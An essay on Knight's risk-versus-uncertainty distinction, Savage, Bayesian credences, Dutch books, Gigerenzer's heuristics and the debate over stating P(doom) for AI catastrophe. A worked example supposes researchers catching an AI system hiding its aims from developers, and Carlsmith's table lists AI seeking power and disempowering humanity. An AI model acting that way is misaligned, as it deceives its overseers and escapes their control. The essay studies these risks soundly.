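# Risk, Uncertainty and Whether to Put Probabilities on Unprecedented AI Catastrophe

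## Risk, uncertainty and subjective probability

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often give a probability that it will cause human extinction, but their figures differ widely. One informed person may say 0.1 percent for this century and another 25 percent. A government that believed the lower figure could treat AI as one of the remote hazards it already plans for, while a government that believed the higher one would have few more urgent problems. Nothing like this has ever happened, so no past case can show which figure is closer to the truth.

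One response is to treat both figures as summaries of what each person knows, argue about the evidence behind them, and then calculate which policy does best. This is optimisation, which means choosing the best option according to a model with estimated or assumed quantities. Many writers on AI risk favour it, especially those around the website LessWrong. The alternative is to deny that such figures are reliable enough to calculate with, and to look for simple rules that need no probability. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules can do better than optimisation when probabilities are unknown. The debate predates AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from an economist writing in 1921 and a statistician writing in 1954.

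### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If every firm knew the probability of each outcome, it could average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, like an insurance premium. Competition would then eliminate profit. Knight's explanation therefore had to rely on a kind of ignorance that averaging cannot remove.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty by sorting probability judgements according to their basis. The chance of throwing a six follows from how the die is made. The chance that a building burns down comes from counting fires among similar buildings, and insurers refine it by dividing buildings into narrower classes. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because too few decisions resemble this one. The manufacturer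 forms an "estimate", and for estimates, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight reserved "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Knight thought that people still judge probabilities when they face uncertainty. A manufacturer considering an expansion estimates how it will turn out and how likely that estimate is to be right. The second estimate takes the form of a fraction, as any probability does. But Knight objected to treating this fraction as a measurement, and wrote that it was "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct.

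Knight also softened the boundary between risk and uncertainty. He argued that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class of similar cases, which forecasters now call a reference class, if they define similarity loosely enough. They can also group cases by the person judging, for example by asking how often a manufacturer has been right before. Knight also held that for someone who treats a case as isolated, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The distinction matters to insurers and firms because they can pool many cases. Human extinction can happen only once, so it cannot be pooled in this way, and Knight's chapter gives less support than its reputation suggests to anyone who wants to rule out assigning a probability to a single catastrophe.

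Economists still dispute what Knight meant. The reading that became standard is that people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction in that form, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, replied that Knight had never denied this, and that by uncertainty he meant conditions in which insurance markets collapse, for instance because insured people take less care. The economist John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of his 2020 book with Mervyn King, regards that reply as rewriting history. He holds that a rational person facing real uncertainty generally says "I don't know".

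Knight's text partly supports both readings. He says plainly both that business people judge probabilities, as LeRoy and Singell maintain, and that those judgements don't measure anything, the point Kay wants to keep.

Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that uncertainty begins before anyone assigns a probability, when people do not know which outcomes to list. An insurer and a customer share the categories "house burns down" and "house doesn't burn down", but a new kind of business has no such agreed list. Their textual case is mixed, since several of the passages they quote concern grouping similar cases together, which is a different difficulty from listing outcomes. But the idea fits AI well, because although everyone can agree on what "humans are extinct by 2100" means, nobody can list all the ways it might happen or all the measures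 that might prevent it.

### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage approached the same difficulty through calculation. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a decision by listing the acts open to a person, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

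| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The cook can work out the best act from the probability that the egg is rotten and the value of each outcome. The method can also handle any further uncertainty that someone has thought to include. For example, a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette can split the two states into four and calculate as before.

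Savage knew that the table of states and acts grows quickly. Taken to its extreme, the method would require a person to foresee every contingency and fix one policy for the rest of life, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He added that people cannot plan a picnic or play chess this way, even after cutting the states and acts to the narrowest reasonable limits. They manage by confining their attention to a "small world", a problem simple enough to set out in full. Savage could give no rules for choosing one and thought the choice a matter of judgement and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* draws on Savage's proverbs to define a large world as one with some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

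*Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) explains that the picnic and the chess game are large worlds for different reasons. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. The rules of chess fix every possibility, but there are about 10<sup>120</sup> sequences of moves, more than any person or machine can search to find the best one.

Gigerenzer equates Knight's risk with Savage's small worlds. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same...*, define a small world as one in which the alternatives, consequences and probabilities are all known, and say that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply Bayesian theory anywhere else. Savage's words do not quite support this. He used that phrase about planning a whole life, and his small worlds do not come with known probabilities. In his omelette example,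 the cook has no statistics on rotten eggs.

A situation can be a small world in Savage's sense and still be uncertain in Gigerenzer's. In *Decision under Uncertainty*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2018) describes two urns of black and white balls, one with equal numbers of each and the other with unknown proportions. A draw from the second urn is a small world because it has two possible results. It is also uncertain because Mousavi and Gigerenzer count a situation as uncertain if the options, the consequences or the probabilities are unknown, and by probabilities they mean only measurable ones.

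Gigerenzer's claim that Savage never offered a theory of everything is better supported. Savage's son, writing in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also reads the picnic passage as limiting optimal choice to small worlds, and Volz and Gigerenzer point out that the second half of Savage's book deals with rules such as minimax, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Still, Savage advised people in a large world to carve out a smaller problem and calculate there. A person who says "25 percent by 2100" has done this by reducing the future to two states. Savage's theory does not settle whether so crude a world keeps enough of what matters to guide a policy, which is a question of judgement.

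### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability for an unprecedented event makes sense only if probability can mean something other than a frequency. According to *The subjective theory*, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy worked out such a meaning independently at about the same time. A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring it by the odds at which the person would bet. Someone who will pay at most 25 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of about 0.25 in rain. Because a pound means more to some people than to others, Ramsey measured the stakes in units of value rather than money, as *The Next Swan* explains. Savage later derived credences from a person's preferences among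 acts. All three held that a consistent person's credences must obey the laws of probability.

Subjective probability is attractive for unprecedented events because it doesn't require a record of past cases. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* takes an example from Gigerenzer, in which a surgeon gave the first heart transplant patient a 70 percent chance of survival. The figure was meaningless as a frequency because there had been no earlier transplants. It could still express the surgeon's confidence, though nobody could have checked it from that single operation.

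Hill separates two claims that people often conflate under the name Bayesianism. The first, about belief, is that a rational person's opinions fit a single set of probabilities. The second, about decision, is that a rational person picks the act with the highest expected value given those probabilities. Someone could accept the first claim, say "about 5 percent" when asked about extinction, and still refuse to base a policy on that figure.

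Credences change with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists model learning itself as the updating of subjective probabilities. The rule for updating, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

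Of the two people from the beginning, the sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, and the other puts it at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose that researchers catch an AI system hiding its aims from its developers, and that both people think this discovery is five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptic's odds become 5 to 999, or about 0.5 percent, and the other person's become 5 to 3, or 62.5 percent. Although both interpreted the same evidence in the same way and updated correctly, the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62. Raising the sceptic's original probability to 25 percent would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 333.

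Bayes' rule specifies how much people should revise a prior probability in light of new evidence, but not what that prior should be. For a disease, doctors can take the prior from records of earlier patients. For AI catastrophe, both the prior and the likelihood ratio are judgements. De Finetti seems to have conceded that it is still useful to talk of uncertainty in such cases, where sensible people disagree about the probability.

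### Gigerenzer and the rationalists

In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, gives his own account of how his research programme differs from two others. After the Second World War, many economists took expected-value calculation and Bayesian updating as the model of reason. From the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman kept that model as the standard and catalogued how people fall short of it. Gigerenzer's group, which formed in the 1990s, questioned the standard. It followed Herbert Simon, who argued that behaviour depends on both the mind and its environment, as cutting depends on both blades of a pair of scissors. On this view, which Gigerenzer calls ecological rationality, a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which people use it.

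These rules are heuristics, which deliberately ignore some of the available information. One example is take-the-best. To judge whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants, a person using it goes through the clues they know, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that distinguishes the two cities. Milan is a regional capital and Modena is not, so the person answers Milan.

Gigerenzer's central claim, as Mousavi and Gigerenzer put it, is that where uncertainty defies the calculation of risks, heuristics can do better than complex optimising strategies if they fit the environment. This is partly because a complex model can fit chance patterns in scarce data that do not last. The claim covers only some simple rules, some optimising models and some environments, though many summaries make it broader. It does not imply that simple rules usually do better, or that stating a credence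 is a mistake. Volz and Gigerenzer go further when they write that under uncertainty "heuristic thinking is required", which does not follow from the narrower claim. Both versions are also hard to apply to extinction, because Mousavi and Gigerenzer judge the fit between a rule and its environment by how well the rule succeeds there, and no rule for avoiding AI catastrophe has a record of successes and failures to inspect.

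The rationalists are a community that formed around LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Their writers shaped many of the early arguments that advanced AI might destroy humanity. They tend to regard probability as a description of someone's knowledge and Bayes' rule as the standard for revising beliefs. Many of them treat Knightian uncertainty as the far end of a scale that runs from well-founded probabilities to very shaky ones. Knight was closer to this view than his reputation suggests, since he saw "all gradations" between the two.

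LessWrong's members discussed Gigerenzer's work from 2009 into the 2010s. One of them wrote a long, sympathetic summary of the 1996 article in which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with five other methods, including multiple regression, at judging which of two German cities was larger. The summary's author thought the site had paid too little attention to Gigerenzer's view, and some readers agreed. Others suspected that the test made the winner, take-the-best, look better than it was, since one can find a problem at which any given method excels, and they asked how many problems the researchers had tried. One reader suggested saving careful reasoning for important matters and using heuristics to choose snacks at the grocery store.

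As that exchange shows, both camps accept that exact Bayesian reasoning is too much work for any real mind. They disagree about whether it is still the ideal to approximate when nobody can list all the possibilities, and about whether a high-stakes, one-off decision is a reason to calculate more or to trust the calculation less.

### When, and whether

Public argument about AI often merges two questions. The first is when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing any job that a person can do from a computer. A forecast of this is called an AI timeline. The second is whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and a person's estimate of that probability is informally called P(doom). One answer does not determine the other. Someone may expect such systems within three years and think catastrophe very unlikely, or expect slow progress that ends in disaster.

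A good timeline forecast names a test and a date, so unlike an estimate of P(doom), it can be checked when the date arrives. If one person makes enough of these forecasts, anyone can check that person's calibration by seeing whether the things they called 20 percent likely happened about 20 percent of the time. This is Knight's method of grouping cases by the person judging them.

The same exercise is not possible for P(doom). The sceptic gives humanity a 99.9 percent chance of surviving to 2100, and the other person gives it 75 percent. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic only slightly, by a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Extinction would favour the other person by a factor of 250, but nobody would be left to record it. A good record on timelines would show that a forecaster understands the pace of AI progress, but trusting the same forecaster about catastrophe requires a further assumption.

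## Arguments from consistency: must every uncertainty have a probability?

No track record can show whether someone's P(doom) is right, so the claim that everyone should state one needs another kind of argument. The oldest such argument appeals to consistency. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

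### A guaranteed loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that an AI system will first pass a certain test in 2027, 40 percent to 2028 and 50 percent to "later or never". Each figure may sound reasonable alone, but exactly one of the three outcomes must happen, and the figures add up to 120 percent. If these are the forecaster's real degrees of belief, then by Ramsey's measure the forecaster should pay £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if the system first passes in 2027, £40 for a similar ticket on 2028 and £50 for one on "later or never". A bookmaker who sells the forecaster all three tickets collects £120 and pays out £100, whichever outcome occurs.

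| Outcome | 2027 ticket | 2028 ticket | Later-or-never ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 2027 | +£70 | −£40 | −£50 | −£20 |
| Passes in 2028 | −£30 | +£60 | −£50 | −£20 |
| Later or never | −£30 | −£40 | +£50 | −£20 |

If the figures had added up to 80 percent, the bookmaker would have made the same profit by buying the tickets from the forecaster instead. Similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose figures break the other laws of probability, and nobody can construct a Dutch book against a person whose figures obey them all.

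The forecaster can avoid the guaranteed loss by changing the figures to 10, 10 and 80 percent, or to 60, 30 and 10, and consistency does not favour either set. The argument also assumes that each person has one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket, but people often have two. Someone might pay up to £20 for the 2027 ticket, demand at least £45 to sell it, and decline to trade in between. As long as this person's three buying prices total no more than £100 and the three selling prices total at least £100, no combination of these bets guarantees a loss. The Dutch book argument is therefore a reason to avoid conflicting probabilities, but it does not show that people must have a single probability for each outcome.

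### Savage's theorem and Gigerenzer's limit on it

Savage tried to supply that reason by starting from preferences instead of prices. He imagined a person who can rank all possible acts and proposed axioms for the ranking. It must be complete, so that for any two acts the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must also satisfy what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

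Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his axioms chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a utility, a number expressing value, for every consequence, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits a given ranking of acts. This result goes further than the Dutch book argument, which assumes a single number for each event, because Savage derived that number from preferences. But his proof needs the completeness axiom. Someone who cannot say whether they would rather bet on an AI catastrophe or on drawing the ace of spades already violates that axiom, and the theorem gives them no reason to think this is a mistake. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make probabilities accurate, since a person who is certain that the Earth is flat can satisfy them all.

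In 2019 Gigerenzer argued that the axioms are binding only in small worlds, where people know all the possible states and consequences. Outside them he saw two obstacles, one of which is the amount of computation required. In 1992 there were ten websites, so a person could check that their preferences among them were complete by making 45 comparisons. By 2016 there were more than a billion, and the same check would have taken about 10<sup>18</sup> comparisons. No mind or machine could make that many, so nobody can have a duty to do so. But a person who scored each website out of 1,000 would have a complete and transitive ranking without comparing any pairs, which weakens the example. Gigerenzer's point holds better for beliefs that bear on one another, because computer scientists have proved that working out the probabilities in a network of such beliefs is, in general, so hard that no known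 method stays practical as the network grows.

The other obstacle is that people often cannot list the states and consequences. Their P(doom) still has to be consistent. Humans will either be extinct by 2100 or not, so giving those possibilities probabilities of 25 and 85 percent would be a contradiction, however little anyone knows about AI.

The difficulty comes when someone uses the 25 percent to choose a policy. In Savage's scheme, acts do not affect which state is true. For example, the cook's decision to use a saucer does not make the egg rotten. But a government that bans some kind of AI does so to make extinction less likely, so extinction cannot be one of Savage's states. The government would need states that its policy does not affect, such as "today's methods are enough to control a superhuman AI", and would then have to list what each policy would lead to in each state, a list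 nobody can complete. A person can therefore still state a consistent P(doom), but Gigerenzer's limit weakens the step from that number to a best policy.

### What inconsistency costs

Gigerenzer also doubted that inconsistency harms people. Economists often illustrate the harm with a "money pump". A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to exchange C for B, a little more to exchange B for A, and a little more to exchange A for C. They have then paid three times to own what they had at the start. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for real victims. Their search produced 107 articles, none of which documented anyone being repeatedly exploited in this way.

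They also looked at preference reversals. Typically, someone would rather play lottery A, with a good chance of a small prize, than lottery B, with a small chance of a large one. Yet the same person would sell A for $3 and B for no less than $5. A trader can sell this person B for $5, exchange it for A, and buy A back for $3, making $2. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether anyone lost money. In three of them, people reversed their preferences much less often once traders had exploited them. In one experiment, the reversal rate fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds. In the fourth study, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39 percent less.

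Searches for evidence that other inconsistencies cause harm found little more. When one of the three researchers asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples, respondents named ten studies. Only one deserved a closer look, and it used hypothetical bets.

As Arkes and colleagues point out, a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and others may have tested for it, found nothing and not published. A failed search counts against a claim only if it would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals, 1,032 reported no test for harm, so they provide almost no evidence against it. In the other four, which partly support the Dutch book argument, inconsistent people lost money to traders, and most responded by becoming more consistent. They could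 learn from their losses because these were small and repeated, which extinction would not be.

Defenders of the Dutch book argument can also reply that the sure loss shows that a person values the same thing in two different ways, which is a fault even if no bookmaker ever exploits it.

Arkes and colleagues argue more convincingly that consistency isn't enough. Someone who gives 99 percent to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 percent to the claim that it does is consistent, but much further from the truth than someone who inconsistently gives 99.9 percent to the claim that it does and 1 percent to its denial. A South African government held a belief like the first person's and delayed treatment for the disease, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

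One experiment compared consistency with accuracy directly. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, questioned 133 people at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, 123 of them economists. The interviewer told them that among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5 percent test positive the first time they take a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and 2.5 percent have the disease. The respondents then estimated how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to get a positive result. Whatever they know about medicine, Bayes' rule fixes the ratio of the two answers:

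P(cancer | positive) ÷ P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) ÷ P(positive) = 2.5 ÷ 5 = 1/2

Answers of 34 and 68 percent, which match the published figures, are therefore consistent, but so are answers of 5 and 10 percent. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with separate questions about how many American men are diagnosed with prostate cancer during their lives (17.7 percent in the published data) and how many die of it (2.8 percent). Among the 125 people in this comparison, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.042). The two people with the least accurate beliefs were among the 24 who were perfectly consistent.

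This is better evidence against a link than the literature review, because the study could have found a strong one. If the true correlation had been one third, a sample of this size would have detected it about 97 percent of the time. It would have detected a correlation of 0.1 only about one time in five, so a weak link remains possible. The design also gave consistency little opportunity to improve accuracy, because someone who handles the ratio correctly has no particular reason to know how many men die of prostate cancer. Researchers would need to test whether people who already know some relevant facts become more accurate when they correct contradictions in their beliefs.

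De Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set comes closer to the truth whatever happens, if closeness is measured by total squared error. The forecaster who said 30, 40 and 50 percent could take 6⅔ points off each figure. If the system passes the test in 2027, the total squared error falls from 0.90 to about 0.89. If it passes in 2028, the total falls from 0.70 to about 0.69, and otherwise from 0.50 to about 0.49. The improvement is certain but tiny, and knowing enough about AI to favour the right year would reduce the error many times more.

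The LessWrong essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* makes a related objection to treating consistency as the mark of good reasoning. It points out that all consistent Bayesians, including those who are badly wrong, expect their probabilities to turn out well calibrated.

### Whether people who must act need a number

Some rationalists argue less from bets and axioms than from the fact that people have to make decisions. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, made this case in 2014 after an argument with someone who favoured Knightian uncertainty. Soares replied that the phrase lumps together several ordinary limitations of a "bounded" Bayesian, one with finite time, memory and self-knowledge, and does not describe a special, immeasurable kind of uncertainty.

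One limitation is that people do not think of every hypothesis, so events they never considered surprise them. Soares imagined giving a 50 percent chance to a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years. Some unforeseen development will probably upset the reasoning behind that figure. But a Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and ask whether surprises would, on the whole, make a cure more or less likely. If there is no reason to expect either, the estimate stays at 50 percent, and the Bayesian expects to make large revisions later.

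Another limitation is that people cannot identify precise probabilities by introspection. Soares would say that a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton is between 66 and 67 million years old, but he would not say in which minute the animal was born. Yet if a powerful being threatened to destroy the world unless he guessed the minute well, he would guess as well as he could. He argued that people often face less absurd versions of this bet in life and cannot refuse them.

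Soares is right that people cannot avoid acting, since doing nothing is also a choice, but this does not mean they need a single probability. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. Someone who will say only "somewhere between 5 and 40 percent" can support it without choosing a figure from that range. Similarly, a sceptic who says 0.1 percent and a worried person who says 25 percent will both support any programme that is worth its cost at 0.1 percent.

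If the programme is worth its cost only when the probability is above 20 percent, the range does not determine what the person should do. The person must still decide, but could follow a general rule, pay for more research first, or even toss a coin. An observer might later say the person acted as if the probability were above 20 percent, but that description can fit the decision even if no such belief caused it.

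A single number becomes more useful as people make more decisions. Suppose someone supports the programme that makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is above 20 percent, then rejects another that makes sense above 15 percent. If nothing else distinguishes the two programmes, those choices are inconsistent. Settling on one figure prevents this. The need to act therefore implies a need for one number only if people's choices should also fit together as a whole, which brings back Savage's axioms. Soares allowed for this gap by writing that people must turn their uncertainty into an ordinary probability unless they refuse to maximise expected utility. He then criticised the main alternative, choosing by the worst case.

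### Catching a ball

Six years before Soares wrote, Yudkowsky was less insistent on stating numbers. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he advised people not to invent probabilities unless they had "some decent basis" for them. He warned that people who turn a vague feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect such events to happen one time in a thousand. He also wrote that "numbers should come from numbers", and that his own essays generally used words such as "maybe" and "probably" because figures like 70 percent would look silly.

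His example was a person trying to catch a ball. Yudkowsky thought it would be foolish to calculate a probability for each possible landing place, update on every glance and work out the expected utility of each movement. The brain's built-in mechanisms do better. Gigerenzer has long used the same task to illustrate a heuristic. A player who sees a high ball coming down can fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of the gaze stays constant. The player then reaches the place where the ball will land without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind.

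Gigerenzer and Yudkowsky therefore give the player almost the same advice but disagree about why it works. Gigerenzer thinks the rule succeeds because it fits the way a ball moves through the air, and he needs no probabilities to explain it. Yudkowsky compares probability theory to the physics underlying everything people do, "inescapably governing, but too expensive to calculate". He accepts that humans will sometimes be open to Dutch books and thinks it matters more to catch the ball. But a player who stopped to answer questions about where the ball might land would still be open to a Dutch book if the answers were inconsistent.

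The advice does not transfer easily to AI catastrophe. Players develop their intuition by missing thousands of catches, but nobody has had that kind of practice at judging the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky suggested that people who have only a gut feeling should probably not turn it into a number, because the feeling may guide them better than an invented number would. That is plausible for a practised skill, but a gut feeling about an unprecedented event may be as baseless as the number.

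### The Large Hadron Collider

Yudkowsky was responding to a dispute about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on. Some people feared that it would create a black hole, or an exotic form of matter, that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar or more violent collisions throughout the universe, and that these have not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

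Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far such arguments should reassure anyone. A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

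To illustrate, they supposed that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is:

P(X) ≈ (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

They had some evidence for the chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test in the Marshall Islands to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The safety argument for an earlier accelerator in the United States had about 30 steps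 and put the risk from exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw in that reasoning, when the machine had already been running for five years. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss flaws in a safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

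For the Collider itself, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They granted, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Even then, to stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed had to be below 0.15 percent. They admitted that nobody had much idea what that chance was, but thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument.

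Yudkowsky had heard the case at a conference on global catastrophic risks. By his account, the speaker applied the two figures of "at least 1 in 1,000" to the Collider, whereas the published paper uses them only for an imaginary report. He objected to "the air of authority given to these numbers pulled out of thin air", not to the thought that the physicists might be wrong. He also thought the numbers were misleading about what would change the speaker's mind. Once someone argues that the analysis might be wrong and that anything could happen then, he reasoned, no further physics paper can remove the worry, so it was disingenuous to suggest that a bit more analysis would make the Collider acceptable. He proposed instead debating the general rule of whether society should ban physics experiments whenever it cannot be certain of the argument that they are safe. He thought people would then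 remember more relevant cases and notice more of the consequences.

Ord and colleagues answer the charge that no paper could ever help by pointing out that adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A new study of black holes at the Collider had combined three such arguments. But if they all rest on the same physical theory, one mistake could invalidate every one, and more papers of the same kind would add little. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore too strong, though it has force where the arguments share assumptions.

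He is more persuasive about the numbers themselves. The formula follows from the laws of probability, and the retraction study gives at least a rough basis for one of its inputs, but the chance of disaster given a flaw has no such basis. In the illustration, the total ranges from about one in a billion if that chance is close to zero to one in a thousand if it is 100%. A result that can vary by a factor of a million depending on a guess is a poor measurement. Still, the formula shows exactly what we don't know, which a general feeling of unease would not.

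The chance that an argument is flawed also matters for estimates of AI catastrophe, particularly very low ones. Suppose a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 percent rests on an argument that has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe would have a 10 percent probability if it were. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 1.1 percent, roughly eleven times the original. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 25 percent.

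Yudkowsky admitted that his attitudes were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He wrote that he would not "wave a magic wand" to remove the inconsistency, and would change his attitudes only once he could see that this made them more accurate, not just more consistent. In the comments, one reader turned the inconsistency into a money pump. Suppose Yudkowsky must draw a number from one to a million and then run the lottery machine, whatever the number. He would be glad to change the rules so that, if the number is 1, the world's fate depends on the Collider being safe instead. He would be equally glad to use another equally secure statement for number 2, and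 so on. After a million changes, the world will end if a randomly chosen statement is false. He expects more than one of the million to be false, so he is worse off than before.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with much of the essay. He wrote that most reasoning about social matters never starts from hard figures, so people should pick a number and revise it as soon as it conflicts with their other numbers. Another reader thought it better to guess the inputs and multiply them than to guess the product, because people multiply badly by instinct. Both defend numbers as a way to find mistakes, a more modest aim than measuring a risk.

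### How numbers became customary

Explicit figures nevertheless became common in writing about AI risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He defined this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. He put the risk from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about 1 in 10, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He asked readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent for AI.

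In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans strategically and has powerful abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
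| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. A reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. But small biases compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5 percent to 12 percent. Soares objected that the method tends to produce low answers, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent and overlook other ways to reach the same outcome.

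According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term P(doom) began as a joke among rationalists in the late 2000s and became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI in 2023. The essay puts Yudkowsky's P(doom) at roughly 95 to 100 percent and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 10 to 20 percent.

Yudkowsky still dislikes the practice. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, discusses his advice to ask people which policy would be enough to prevent extinction instead of asking for their p(doom). One commenter quotes him calling some of his own figures rough and saying that it "may do violence to your own mind" to force intuitions into that form. Many rationalists in the discussion disagreed with him. The commenter who quoted him thought that numbers make views clearer and easier to check against one another. Another replied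 that two people who both say "seven" may wrongly conclude that they agree, when they reached the figure by unrelated routes. The post recommends giving a range, and stating the risk from building superintelligence soon with present methods separately from the overall risk.

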